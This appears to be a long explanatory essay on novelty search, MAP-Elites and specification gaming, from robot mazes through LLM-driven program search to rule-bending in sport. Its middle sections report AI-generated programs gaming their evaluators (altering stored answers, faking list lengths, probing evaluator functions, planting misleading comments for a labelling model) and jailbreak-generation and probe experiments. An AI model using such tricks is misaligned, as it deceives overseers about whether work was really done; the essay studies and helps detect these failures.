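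Suppose robots drive along a corridor, the descriptor is where each one stops, and k is 2. Earlier robots stopped at 0, 1 and 2 metres. A new robot that stops at 6 metres is 4 and 5 metres from its two nearest neighbours, so it scores the average, 4.5. Once that robot is in the archive, a second one that stops at 6 metres is 0 and 4 metres from its nearest neighbours and scores 2. If the second robot also enters the archive, a third scores 0. The score for a trick therefore falls as robots repeat it, whereas an ordinary objective rewards the trick every time.

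The program still tests every candidate against the goal, but only to know when to stop.

Lehman and Stanley argue that a search with no fixed objective would not wander forever, because there are far fewer behaviours than programs. Many programs do the same thing, and walls and physics limit what a robot can do. They also used NEAT, which starts with small neural networks and gradually adds parts to them, so the search tends to find simple behaviours before complicated ones. For example, once it has found all the easy ways for a simulated walker to fall over, it can find something new only in walkers that stay upright for a while.

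### Mazes and a walking robot

In the main experiment, a neural network steered a simulated robot through a maze. Six sensors measured the distance to the nearest obstacles, and four others indicated the direction of the goal. Lehman and Stanley drew two mazes with dead ends that led towards the goal. In the harder one, the robot had to go a long way in what looked like the wrong direction.

The experiments compared three ways of scoring the robots and kept every other setting the same. The objective-driven control scored a robot by its straight-line distance from the goal when time ran out. Novelty search used the robot's final position as its descriptor. The third method assigned scores at random. Each method had 40 runs per maze, with up to 250,000 candidates in each run. A robot counted as solving the maze if it finished within five units of the goal.

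| Score | Medium maze solved | Hard maze solved |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty of final position | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Random | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

On the medium maze, novelty search needed 18,274 candidates on average, while the objective-driven search needed 56,334. On the hard maze, novelty search needed 35,109 in the runs that succeeded. The paper reports three successes for the objective-driven search on the hard maze in one passage and four in a later one, a difference too small to matter.

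The random control shows that the score caused the failure on the hard maze. Scoring by closeness to the goal worked clearly better than chance on the medium maze, but no better than chance on the hard one. The same learning method solved the hard maze almost every time when the score was based on novelty.

Lehman and Stanley conclude that the fault lay in pursuing the objective at all, but their experiment shows only that a bad measure of progress can be worse than none. The objective-driven search measured progress by straight-line distance to the goal, which ignores walls. Measuring distance along the corridors would have led the robots to the goal. Lehman and Stanley could fairly answer that a designer has to solve the maze before measuring that distance, and that nobody knows the route to an ambitious research goal in advance.

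Novelty search also had some help from its designers, who chose final position as the descriptor because the goal was a place. They say the descriptor must capture the kinds of behaviour that a researcher hopes to distinguish. With final position as the descriptor, looking for new behaviour meant spreading out across an enclosed maze that contained the goal.

*Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* reports that novelty search also did better on a wide variety of randomly generated mazes, so the result does not depend on one maze. *BR-NS* (2021), which proposes a version of the algorithm without an archive, again found that searches scored by distance got stuck in dead ends while novelty search reached the goal.

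A harder test involved a simulated two-legged robot with no torso, which had 15 seconds to walk as far as it could. Its only sensors detected whether each foot was on the ground. The descriptor was the position of its centre of mass, recorded once a second. Over 50 runs, the best walkers from novelty search covered 4.04 metres on average, compared with 2.88 for a search that rewarded distance. The best gait overall covered 13.7 metres with novelty search and 6.8 with the distance-based search. More than 40 per cent of the distance-based runs ended with a robot that took fewer than four steps, which suggests that lunging forward scored well enough early on to displace walking.

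The walking result is more impressive than the maze result because it is less obvious that rewarding new lists of positions would produce a good gait. However, the novelty score used more information than the distance score, since it included positions along the way. Lehman and Stanley argue that adding those positions to the distance score would have favoured a certain style of walking.

### Where novelty search gets lost

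The strongest evidence against novelty search comes from the same paper. Lehman and Stanley removed two of the hard maze's outer walls, so that a robot could drive out into empty space. Novelty search then solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs. Outside the walls, a robot could always reach a new place by heading off at a slightly different angle, without learning anything about corridors. Objective-driven search did no better, solving the maze in 2 of 100 runs.

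Novelty search can also fail in enclosed mazes. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* added two harder mazes to the original pair. Novelty search succeeded in 49 and 48 runs on the original mazes, but in 39 and 24 on the harder ones. The researchers also had to test different values of k, the number of neighbours, and on the hardest maze 10 worked better than the usual 15.

A longer descriptor enlarges the space of behaviours, but this does not always make the search harder. Lehman and Stanley recorded each robot's position up to 200 times during a run, giving a descriptor of 400 numbers, and the number of candidates needed to solve the hard maze hardly changed. They think NEAT protected the search, because a network usually needs many parts to produce aimless, erratic behaviour, and the search reaches large networks late. The search failed in the open maze because differences were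 so easy to produce, not because the behaviour space was large.

They also made the descriptor coarser by laying a grid over the maze and treating all robots that finished in the same square as identical. The search still solved the maze consistently with a grid of only four squares. With the worst grid, which had 16 squares, it needed 117,107 candidates on average, about three times the usual number. Of 960 runs over 24 grids, only four failed to solve the maze within 500,000 candidates.

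A different coarse descriptor, distance from the goal, did much more harm, and novelty search solved the maze in only 11 of 40 runs. Robots at opposite ends of the maze can be equally far from the goal, so a robot that had found a promising corridor could look the same as one in a dead end. Lehman and Stanley conclude that merging behaviours is useful when it hides differences unrelated to the goal, but harmful when it hides stepping stones. The rule is sensible but hard to apply in advance, since it requires some idea of what the stepping stones are.

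Later researchers mostly agree that the descriptor is the hard part. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) calls it the most challenging aspect of the method and reports that novelty search "becomes lost in unrestricted domains". It suggests letting a person guide the search, with novelty and objectives as aids. *Discovering and Exploiting Sparse Rewards in a Learned Behavior Space* (2021) proposes that the program learn the behaviour space instead of using one designed by hand. This saves the designer some work, but a learned descriptor can have blind spots too, and they may be harder for people to see.

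The archive can also fail. *BR-NS* explains that in behaviour spaces with many dimensions, a search whose archive is too small may repeatedly return to old behaviours, because it rewards them as new once they are no longer in the archive. This hardly mattered in the two-dimensional maze, since Lehman and Stanley limited the archive to its 250 latest entries and solved the hard maze in all 40 runs.

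### Minimal criteria and mixed objectives

Lehman and Stanley did not claim that novelty search is better in general. They expected it to struggle where the range of behaviour has no natural limits, for example in sorting patterns into categories. They also discussed two ways to restore some direction to the search.

A minimal criterion is a condition that every candidate must meet before its novelty counts. The idea comes from nature, where organisms live in very different ways but every lineage has to reproduce. In the open maze, a suitable criterion might be that the robot finishes inside the original walls. The search would then get no credit for the endless new places outside, but the criterion wouldn't indicate which way to go inside. A criterion that is too strict will, like an objective, throw out stepping stones.

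The other is to reward novelty and progress together. Lehman and Stanley describe how Jean-Baptiste Mouret reran the maze experiment with several combinations of scores. Novelty alone solved the maze fastest, while novelty combined with closeness to the goal produced more exact solutions. This is expected because novelty search does not reward improving a solution it has already found.

### MAP-Elites and the damaged robot

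Mouret and Jeff Clune, two members of the team that built the six-legged robot, combined variety with performance in a different way. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) describes MAP-Elites, the algorithm that found the robot's gaits. It aims to show how well each kind of solution can perform, rather than return a single best solution. The algorithm divides the range of a behaviour descriptor into cells and keeps the best candidate found for each one. To make a new candidate, it picks an occupied cell at random, copies the candidate in it and varies the copy.

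The algorithm still has an objective, but candidates compete only with others of the same kind. A slow gait can survive if it is of an unusual kind, and one of its copies may land in a different cell and be the fastest gait there. The method therefore protects stepping stones without identifying them. Other researchers have since used it widely. LORIA's *Quality Diversity Algorithms*, a web page from a French computing laboratory, lists AlphaEvolve and Meta's Llama 3 among the projects that have used it.

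The main drawback of MAP-Elites is that the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of measurements. With five levels for each measurement, six measurements give 15,625 cells and 12 give about 244 million. In *Using Centroidal Voronoi Tessellations to Scale Up the Multi-dimensional Archive of Phenotypic Elites Algorithm*, Vassiliades, Chatzilygeroudis and Mouret (2016) propose dividing the space into a chosen number of regions, however many measurements there are.

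Cully and colleagues tested whether their store of gaits helped a damaged robot. When the robot slows down, it tries a stored gait that was fast in simulation and measures its real speed. It then revises its speed predictions for that gait and for gaits with similar foot contact, so if a gait that relies on a broken leg does badly, the predictions for similar gaits fall too. The robot chooses the next gait by considering both its predicted speed and the uncertainty of that prediction. The search stops once a gait's measured speed is above 90 per cent of the highest speed the robot still predicts for any stored gait.

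The team built eight collections of gaits and tested each one five times in each of six conditions, for a total of 240 experiments. They compared the results with a standard gait that engineers had designed by hand.

| Condition | Median speed with stored gaits (m/s) | Speed of the standard gait (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| One leg without power | 0.22 | 0.03 |
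| One leg missing | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Two legs missing | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.30 | 0.12 |

Across the four kinds of unrepaired damage, the robot typically adapted in about a minute and eight trials. When the researchers applied the same kind of learning directly to the 36 numbers that define a gait, without the stored gaits, it found no gait that worked. The team also stored postures for a robotic arm with eight joints, which had to drop a ball into a bin. The arm adapted to 14 kinds of damage, usually in under 30 seconds.

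This is good evidence that variety can be useful in itself, since the fastest gait for a healthy robot may depend on a leg that later breaks. It also partly answers the complaint about descriptors, because Cully and colleagues got similar results when they described gaits by body orientation instead of foot contact, and even when they picked six measurements at random from 63. A poor choice of descriptor probably did less harm here than in the maze because the robot tested stored gaits before relying on them.

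### How searches have gamed novelty and diversity

Dharna and colleagues report several cases in which the measure of variety was flawed. In one, Peter Whidden trained an agent to play the video game Pokémon Red, in which a player can go a very long time without an obvious success. To encourage exploration, he had the program store small copies of earlier screens. If none of them closely matched the current screen, the agent earned a reward and the program stored the new screen too.

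The agent quickly learned to leave the room where the game begins, but once outdoors, it stayed in one part of the first town. Animated water and flowers and wandering characters kept changing the screen there, so it kept counting as new, and watching it earned more reward than walking to the next town. Whidden raised the threshold for novelty so that the animations no longer counted, and the agent went on to explore the rest of the map.

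Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after an imagined agent that cannot stop watching a screen full of random noise. The empty ground in the open maze caused much the same problem as the flowers. Both supplied endless differences from which the agent learned nothing it could use elsewhere. Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness includes a learnability condition meant to exclude such cases, but Whidden's reward measured only whether a screen was new.

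Dharna and colleagues point out that an agent detecting the presence of flowers, rather than their exact shape and colour, would not have fallen into this trap. They suspect that it might then find some other source of endless novelty at the higher level. A threshold high enough to ignore every animation might also ignore a small but very important change on the screen.

ACES, a system by Pourcel and colleagues that generates programming puzzles, had a fault in how it sorted its results. It described each puzzle by which of ten skills a solver would need and tried to fill an archive with every combination, which makes 1,024 cells if each skill is either needed or not. One language model wrote a puzzle and its solution, a program checked that the solution was correct, and a second language model read the code and labelled the skills.

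In one experiment, the researchers started the archive with only three puzzles. The model that wrote the puzzles began to put a comment at the top of its code that listed advanced skills the puzzle supposedly required, when the code was simple and unrelated to them. The labelling model copied those skills into its label. Most of the archive filled up, and the system appeared to be producing a wide range of sophisticated problems. The researchers stopped this by hiding the comments from the labelling model.

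The correctness check could not have prevented this failure, because the solutions passed it and the error was in the label that determined where each puzzle belonged.

The performance score can fail too. Rainbow Teaming, which uses MAP-Elites to look for weaknesses in language models, filled its archive with ineffective entries because the scoring program wrongly gave them high scores.

The humanoid that moved on its hips is harder to classify. Researchers who train simulated humanoids usually end a run when the torso drops below a certain height. This saves computing time and makes learning easier, because a robot that walks well for ten seconds and then thrashes on the floor can lose so much reward that its good steps look bad. Batra and colleagues removed the limit to see what their algorithm would find. The algorithm tried to find a gait for each possible amount of foot contact, and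 they had assumed that zero was impossible. The humanoid fell over and pushed itself along on its hips, with its torso and hands in the air and its feet almost never touching the ground.

Dharna and colleagues call this an exploit, which seems a little harsh, since Batra and colleagues were asking what would happen without the limit. Still, the gait would be useless to someone who wanted a humanoid to walk. The height limit is in effect a minimal criterion. The experiment shows that it excludes a way of moving that most people would not call walking, and so prevents them from learning that the body can move that way.

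### When removing the objective helps

Removing the objective helps most when a search could otherwise exploit the same loophole repeatedly. If robots are scored on distance, every robot that lunges forward is rewarded, so lungers can take over the population. Novelty search rewards lunging only until its archive contains a few examples, and then it favors other behaviors. This works if the search runs out of easy ways to be different, as it does on the floor of an enclosed maze, but fails if there is an endless supply of them, as there was outside the maze walls and in front of the flowers.

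Novelty search does not fix faults in the simulator, and might make their effects worse. If a bug threw a robot through a wall, the robot would land somewhere new and earn a high novelty score. Such a search would be useful for finding bugs, but anyone using it to find a gait would have to check the results outside the simulator, as Cully and colleagues did with a real robot.

MAP-Elites is also less reliable for cells that are hard to fill. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a search tries a million candidates and the descriptor wrongly assigns 100 of them to a certain cell. If 10,000 candidates really belong in that cell, and every candidate assigned to it is equally likely to have the best score, the one that is kept has a 99 per cent chance of belonging there. If only ten belong there, the chance is 9 per cent. The rarest kinds of solution, which are often the ones people most want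 to see, are therefore the most likely to be misclassified. An entry in a cell that everyone expected to stay empty deserves a close look, and so does an archive that filled up suspiciously well, like that of ACES.

A descriptor is still easier to write than an objective. The designer of a maze search needs to know that location matters, but not which locations lead to the goal. The coarse grids and the randomly chosen gait measurements show that even a rough descriptor can be good enough. Whidden also knew that location mattered, but his program compared pixels, which changed in the first town even when the agent stayed where it was.

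## What users of language-model-driven search report

Whidden's agent could only press the buttons of a game, so he lost little more than computing time to its exploit. In language-model-driven search, the candidates are programs, and the evaluator has to run each one to score it, so a candidate can affect the computer that scores it.

A gait for the six-legged robot was a list of 36 numbers that could only move simulated joints. A program can also change variables that other code relies on, or return something the evaluator was not built to handle. Alex Novikov, who worked on FunSearch, told Dharna and colleagues that running a language model's code to judge it seems particularly prone to reward hacking, probably more so than evolving more restricted kinds of object. Over time, his team saw programs that:

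- changed their own input or the global variables, which several parts of a program share;
- called functions in other software libraries after guessing what the functions were named;
- returned the wrong type of output, such as complex numbers where the scoring code expected ordinary decimals;
- returned unusual output that the scoring code handled badly, such as a set of vectors that were all the same;
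- found the stored answer in the computer's memory and altered it to make it easier to match.

The type of output a candidate can return matters, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose an evaluator subtracts the square of a candidate's error from its score. The square of a real number is never negative, so a real error can't raise the score. But if the candidate returns an output that makes the error the imaginary number 10i, the square is −100, and subtracting it adds 100 points. Isolating the candidate from the scoring code would protect the stored answer but not prevent this trick, because the evaluator still has to read the output.

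Random mutation can also find such tricks, as it did in the program-repair system. But a language model has learned from a great deal of human code, so it can reasonably guess a function's name, which random changes to the text would almost never produce.

### A study of AlphaEvolve's users

*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) studied 11 mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve for three months. The participants were faculty and senior researchers at universities in the United States and Europe, and some of them rarely wrote code. Together they ran more than 2,300 experiments on their own problems in combinatorics, geometry and probability.

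Each participant had a 45-minute introduction and could then use the system freely. After three or four weeks, the researchers interviewed them for 45 to 60 minutes. They also collected messages from a discussion channel and records of every experiment. Two researchers independently sorted the interviews and messages into themes. The researchers work for Google DeepMind, which makes AlphaEvolve, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate its faults.

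One study of AlphaEvolve users describes reward hacking as a frequent failure pattern in their experiments. One participant said that often, when they thought the search was doing well, "it was cheating". The study doesn't count the exploits, so it doesn't show what share of the experiments they affected.

In one case, a program created its own type of list and changed how its length was computed. This exploit did not require editing the evaluation function, which AlphaEvolve cannot do, because Python, the candidates' programming language, finds an object's length by running code that belongs to the object. A list of ten points can therefore return a length of 1,000, and an evaluator that relies on this number will count 1,000 points.

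AlphaEvolve's makers had tried to prevent such problems with a critique agent, a language model that examines the set-up before a search begins. Its prompt describes patterns that had led to exploits. Bäuerle and colleagues report that the agent was good at catching common problems early and that users found it helpful, but exploits still commonly appeared once a search was running. The researchers do not say how many exploits the agent missed or what kind they were, and they concede that evidence for the effectiveness of such tools is limited.

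The mathematicians caught many of the remaining exploits themselves. They looked at score charts and pictures of the objects the programs had built, since some of the programs ran to more than a thousand lines. They often started with a short run, watched what went wrong, changed the evaluator and started again before committing to a run of several days. They had no strict limits on computing, so they could restart more freely than most researchers.

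Part of the work was figuring out what the score should reward. One user wanted to use as few flat surfaces as possible to slice all the edges of a shape. The search made no progress because the score gave no credit for coming close. A member of the AlphaEvolve team suggested rewarding partial solutions, but the user warned that slicing 99 per cent of the edges is a very different problem from slicing all of them. They discussed a heavy penalty for each missed edge, which would guide the search while still favouring complete solutions.

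Several participants published papers on what they found, so the system was useful to them despite frequent exploits. However, one said it took "a lot of effort to close the loopholes".

### How often an exploit wins

Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) provide some of the missing counts in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*. They ran three evolutionary search systems on five tasks, 40 times per combination, for a total of 600 runs. They then checked whether the best program from each run had performed its task, rerunning the program when the records were inconclusive.

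The most dramatic exploit occurred in a task to schedule 300 database transactions so that they finish quickly. One program scheduled only three of them and scored about five times as well as the baseline. Another task, PRISM, is to distribute requests among servers that run language models, and CloudCast is to send data between cloud services as cheaply as possible. The other two tasks are to pack circles into a square and to place points so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible (the Heilbronn problem).

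| Task | What the scorer accepted | Runs whose best program failed the check |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction scheduling | A schedule with 3 of the 300 transactions | 3 of 120 |
| CloudCast | A plan that sent no data | 2 of 113 |
| CloudCast | A plan that misstated its price | 2 of 113 |
| PRISM | A server that answered 2% of requests | 22 of 120 |
| Circle packing | No faulty programs found | 0 of 120 |
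| Heilbronn problem | No faulty programs found | 0 of 120 |

The evaluators for the two geometry tasks have built-in checks on the output, such as rejecting any arrangement with a point outside the permitted area. These checks probably explain the zero counts better than any difference in how the searches behaved. The other counts are minimums because the audit covered only certain kinds of failure.

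People who use these systems often do several runs and keep the best result, which makes them more likely to end up with an exploit. At a rate of three runs in 120, and if each exploit outscores every legitimate program, someone who keeps the best of 40 runs has about a 64 per cent chance of keeping an exploit. Selection can also favour exploits within a run. In the worst transaction-scheduling run, the 69 highest-scoring programs all used the same exploit, and more than a third of all candidates had its score.

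These rates also depend on the language model. The main runs used GPT-5 mini. When Oved and colleagues repeated the three computing tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, all 118 winning scheduling programs they checked placed every transaction, but three winning CloudCast programs reported incorrect prices.

### Speed-ups that outsiders tested

An exploit can also reach publication. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced *The AI CUDA Engineer*, a system that used language models and evolutionary search to write CUDA kernels, the small programs that run calculations on Nvidia's graphics chips. Sakana claimed its kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than common operations in PyTorch, a standard machine learning library.

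Sakana had released its code and kernels, so other programmers could test them. One reported that a kernel with a claimed speed-up of 150 times was about three times slower than the standard version. Sakana then acknowledged that the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code, which let some kernels avoid the check for correct answers. The company said it had strengthened the evaluation and would revise its results.

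Speed is an especially risky objective because the fastest way to do a calculation is to skip it. Only the correctness check prevents this, and a gap in that check is likely to produce the largest speed-ups, so Sakana's most impressive numbers most needed checking. Outsiders corrected them quickly, which was possible only because the company had published more than the numbers.

### Throwing out the highest scores

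Sakarvadia, Ciccone and Raffel (2026), in *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery*, also used the CloudCast task. They read programs written by Gemini 3.5 Flash and found some that did more than plan the transfers from the information provided. One searched the running functions for names containing "sim", "eval" or "runner", then tried to use what it found to score many plans and submit the best one.

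The best honest programs scored about 0.01, while exploits typically scored above 0.015. Sakarvadia and colleagues therefore discarded every result above 0.015. The score in this task is

1 / (1 + cost),

with the cost in dollars. A score of 0.01 means a cost of 99 dollars, and a score of 0.015 means a cost of about 66. So the rule would also throw out an honest program that cut the cost of the best known solution by slightly more than a third.

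The rule is defensible for their purpose of comparing search methods, since a few exploits could have dominated the averages. But using it to search for a more efficient way to move data means assuming that no large improvement exists. The rule would treat a breakthrough the same as a cheat, without anyone reading the program. Hodjat's team kept their multiplexer because they tested it.

The rule can also miss exploits that raise the score only slightly. In the audit by Oved and colleagues, CloudCast's simulator calculated the price of a plan from data submitted by the candidate program, so a program could make its plan look cheap by misstating the network's prices. In one set of runs, removing such a program lowered the best score by only about 3 per cent, so a cut-off 50 per cent above the best honest score would not have caught it. They caught it by comparing the network in the plan with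 the real one, a check that does not depend on the size of the score.

A cut-off is easier to justify when it comes from a limit on what is possible. For example, a graphics chip needs a minimum time to read its data, so a kernel that appears to finish sooner must be skipping work or interfering with the timer. The CloudCast cut-off was based on the best results so far, which a discovery is supposed to beat.

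Some of the discarded programs may have been useful. Sakarvadia and colleagues reasonably call it reward hacking when a program uses the evaluator to choose between plans. But if the evaluator calculated the plans' costs correctly, the winning plan might be cheap, and a company that needed to send that data once might be glad to have it. The task, however, was to produce a planning method that works without the evaluator, and such a program would not do that.

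### Three scores for one model

How exploits are scored can also change how capable a model appears. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 it gave figures of 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours for the same behaviour by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how METR scored the model's cheating.

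In general, an evaluator can count an attempt that involved cheating as a failure, leave it out, or count it as a success. Each choice relies on an assumption:

- Counting it as a failure gives the lowest estimate. It may understate ability, because a model that found a shortcut might also have been able to do the task properly.
- Leaving it out assumes that the model would have done about as well on those tasks as on similar ones where it did not cheat. This is doubtful if it cheats mostly when a task is too hard.
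- Counting it as a success gives the highest estimate. It measures the ability to get a task accepted, which matters to anyone worried about what the model could get past a check, but says little about whether it could do the work.

METR does not consider its June figures robust, so the exact numbers deserve little weight, but their spread is still informative. When a model cheats often enough, its score depends mostly on how the testers chose to classify the cheating. Results that don't explain this choice are hard to interpret, and models are hard to compare when their testers chose differently.

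### A search for better safety probes

Not every flaw in a search produces an exploit. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, used AlphaEvolve to improve a probe, a small program that reads a language model's internal activity and flags dangerous requests, in this case requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes take far less computation than having a second language model read everything, but they often fail on very long prompts.

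The search began with a probe that took a weighted average over the whole prompt, so a short harmful passage could get lost. AlphaEvolve generated and tested about 2,500 designs, and Kramár and colleagues report that this closed about half the gap in test error between the original probe and the best possible performance. The two designs they selected relied heavily on the highest-scoring parts of the prompt instead of an average. The researchers had come up with a similar idea themselves, which is some evidence that the search had found a real improvement.

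However, the scores overstated the progress. A probe's performance depends partly on the random numbers used to start its training, and Kramár and colleagues believe that a large early gain came from selecting probes with lucky starts. They reduced this effect by training each design several times. On separate test data, the evolved probes improved less than their search scores suggested, as the winner's curse would predict.

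The detailed results also show what happened with jailbreaks (requests disguised to get past safeguards) and with false alarms on long, ordinary prompts, neither of which the objective included.

| Error on test data | Original probe | Early evolved probe | Final evolved probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks missed in long prompts | 87.9% | 7.8% | 4.8% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 2.4% | 42.3% | 11.3% |
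| False alarms on long, ordinary prompts | 0.0% | 1.1% | 1.7% |
| Overall weighted error | 3.5% | 2.9% | 2.5% |

The evolved probes were much better at catching attacks in long prompts, but worse on both measures that the objective omitted. Calling them exploits would be harsh, since they served the intended goal better overall. The original probe's lack of false alarms also counts for less because it hardly flagged anything in long prompts. But a team that cared mainly about jailbreaks would have been better off keeping the original probe.

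A separate search, in which AlphaEvolve wrote prompts for generating jailbreaks, did produce a plain exploit. Some of the jailbreaks were so long that they crashed the servers, and the evaluator counted the missing reply as a successful attack. Kramár and colleagues mitigated the problem by counting a missing reply as a failed attack.

Late in the first search, the best programs also contained odd comments about "Holographic Attention" and "frequency modulators". Kramár and colleagues suspect that these came from one of their own prompts, which had asked for a crazy idea that nobody else would think of. A reader who trusted the comments might have thought the search had found stranger ideas than the code contained.

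### Whether evolution supplies the ideas

People often credit evolution for these systems' creativity, because each program can build on earlier ones. A simple test is to remove evolution, so that the language model writes many programs independently from the same task description and the evaluator picks the best.

Researchers have usually compared evolutionary search with independent sampling by giving both the same number of attempts, which Oved and colleagues argue is unfair. The prompt in evolutionary search contains the current program and some earlier ones, and grows as the run continues. Oved and colleagues found that one evolutionary attempt used between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens, the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, while an independent attempt used between 4,000 and 6,000. A researcher could therefore run almost six independent attempts for the price of one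 evolutionary attempt.

After removing the exploits, Oved and colleagues compared evolution with independent sampling at equal cost, using three search systems on five tasks. The margin was 5 per cent or less in 12 of the 15 comparisons, of which evolution won 11 and independent sampling narrowly won one. In the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem, evolution won by 23 to 28 per cent.

Removing the exploits changed the largest result more than correcting the cost did. On transaction scheduling, one evolutionary system had appeared to be five times as good as independent sampling. Its lead fell to 2 per cent once every program had to schedule all 300 transactions. Most of the original lead came from a flaw in the scorer, so it was not evidence of evolution's creativity.

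The comparison's main limits are its budget and its choice of model. Independent sampling had almost stopped improving when the budget ran out, while the evolutionary searches were still getting better, so a longer comparison would probably favour evolution. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, evolution's average lead was 30 per cent on the three computing tasks and more than 50 per cent on CloudCast.

Sakarvadia and colleagues found similarly mixed results with 12 simple search methods. Independent attempts to improve a starting program beat some of the methods but not all, and the best method varied with the task and the model. The most reliable approach was to spend part of the budget on independent attempts and then refine the best of them. Starting three established systems from a program found this way raised their final scores by 2 to 21 per cent, with the total budget unchanged.

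They also found that the candidates in a sequential search became more alike over time. Forcing the search to keep more varied programs did not reliably improve the results. Different measures of variety may explain why this seems to conflict with the success of novelty search in mazes. Sakarvadia and colleagues compared the text of the programs, whereas Lehman and Stanley compared where the robots ended up. Programs with different text can produce the same plan, so varied text may do little to preserve stepping stones.

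When independent sampling does nearly as well as evolutionary search, the model could probably have produced most of the useful ideas from the start, and the evaluator mainly picked them out. On the Heilbronn problem, small changes to a good program kept improving it, so the accumulated steps account for more of the result. Novikov also attributes FunSearch's cap sets mostly to evolution. He says the models his team used were simple and had no advanced knowledge of the problem, so the creativity came from "hill climbing in the code space". That is plausible, but a fair test would give the same model an equal number of independent attempts.

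The source of the ideas affects what happens after an exploit appears, but not whether a result is valid. In independent sampling, an exploit may get the highest score, but it does not affect the remaining attempts because the model does not receive it as input. In evolutionary search, the model receives the exploit as an example of a good program and may use the rest of the search budget to refine it.

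## How sport, engineering and law treat rule-bending inventions

An evolutionary search copies whatever scores well, so an exploit can spread until somebody changes the evaluator. Winning tricks spread in sport too, because rivals copy them. But a sport has a governing body that can decide whether to allow a trick, and courts and parliaments make similar decisions about tax schemes.

The security technologist Bruce Schneier calls all such tricks hacks. *A Hacker's Mind (Book Review)* (2023) quotes the definition from his book *A Hacker's Mind*, in which a hack is an activity a system allows "that subverts the rules or norms of the system" at the expense of someone else the system affects. In *Book Bite*, a summary of the book, Schneier defines a hack more briefly as something the system permits but its designers neither anticipated nor wanted, which is close to specification gaming. The longer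 definition also requires a victim, but that excludes little in sport, where almost any successful invention deprives somebody of a medal.

Schneier also describes how a hack becomes normal. Someone discovers it, it becomes popular, and eventually the people in charge notice. They then either change the system to prevent the hack or make it part of the system. Formula One's rules did not set the number of wheels, so a six-wheeled car was allowed until the governing body changed them. The filibuster, which Schneier traces to a Roman senator in 60 BCE, has instead become an ordinary part of the United States Senate.

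He adds that rich people's hacks are more likely to become normal because the rich can influence whoever decides. So a hack's survival is poor evidence that it was good, and the reasons people gave for accepting or rejecting it matter more.

### A jump, a kick and a swimsuit

The rules of the high jump require athletes to take off from one foot and leave the bar in place, but otherwise allow almost any style. They used to forbid diving over the bar head first, and at the 1932 Olympics Babe Didrikson took silver after judges ruled that she had done so. That restriction had gone by 1968, when Dick Fosbury won the Olympic title by going over head first with his back to the bar. Arching over the bar this way can let an athlete clear it with a lower centre of mass than in older styles.

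Fosbury jumped 2.24 metres, an Olympic record but 4 centimetres below the world record. No jumper using his style held the world record until 1973, and a jumper using the older straddle style broke it in 1977. The advantage of Fosbury's style was therefore real but hard to measure, and it may have been fairly small at first. Nearly all the top jumpers had switched to it by the mid-1970s anyway.

Officials allowed the flop. Some coaches feared that children who copied it would break their necks. That worry would have been sensible a few years earlier, when jumpers landed in sand or on low piles of matting, but deep foam mats had removed most of the danger. As with the elbow gait, people had assumed that a certain way of moving was necessary, though no rule required it. The flop changed what the whole sport accepts.

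Swimming officials allowed part of an invention in backstroke. The rules required swimmers to stay on their backs but did not limit how far they could travel underwater. David Berkoff, an American, swam well over half of the first length underwater, kicking with both legs together like a dolphin, because a swimmer meets less resistance there. In the heats of the 100 metres at the 1988 Olympics, he set a world record of 54.51 seconds, beating his own record from the month before by 0.40 seconds. He lost the final to Daichi Suzuki of Japan, who also kicked a long way underwater.

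FINA, swimming's governing body, then limited the underwater part to 10 metres after the start and each turn, and later raised the limit to 15. The usual reasons given for the limit are that swimmers might black out and that the race was turning into an underwater contest. In a 50-metre pool, backstrokers can still cover 30 of the 100 metres underwater, so the rule preserved the technique while keeping most of the race on the surface.

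Swimming's governing body eventually banned the swimsuits. In February 2008 Speedo launched the LZR Racer, which had polyurethane panels, compressed the body and trapped air for buoyancy. Other companies soon made suits entirely of polyurethane. The men's 50 metres freestyle record had stood at 21.64 seconds since 2000, and by the end of 2009 it was 20.91, an improvement of over 3 per cent. Some of that came from the swimmers, but the record in such a short event rarely falls so quickly.

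In July 2009 FINA's members voted almost unanimously to allow only woven textile suits of limited length from the following January. FINA explained that swimming is "essentially based on the physical performance of the athlete". The races at that year's world championships began two days after the vote, and swimmers broke 43 world records in suits that the new rule would ban.

That principle does not quite separate the suits from the flop, which also depended on new technology, the foam landing mat. But the mat only cushions the landing, and everyone at a competition uses the same one. A polyurethane suit helps the swimmer go faster, so the swimmer's time depends partly on the suit.

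### The fan car

A Formula One car corners faster if the air presses it onto the track, an effect called downforce. In 1978 the Lotus team produced a lot of downforce by shaping air channels into the underside of its car. Gordon Murray, who designed cars for the rival Brabham team, had a wide, flat engine in the space Lotus used for these channels. He could get a similar effect by using a fan to suck air from under the car, but the rules prohibited movable devices whose primary function was aerodynamic.

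Murray told Motor Sport, in *Vacuum clean-up*, that he had consulted a dictionary and lawyers and concluded that "primary" meant more than 50 per cent. He therefore also used the fan to draw air through the radiator. According to the magazine's *The Brabham-Alfa Romeo fan*, he put the split at 70 per cent cooling and 30 per cent downforce, and the officials accepted this without seeing the car. Four teams protested before the car's first race, the Swedish Grand Prix, which Niki Lauda won in it by more than half a minute.

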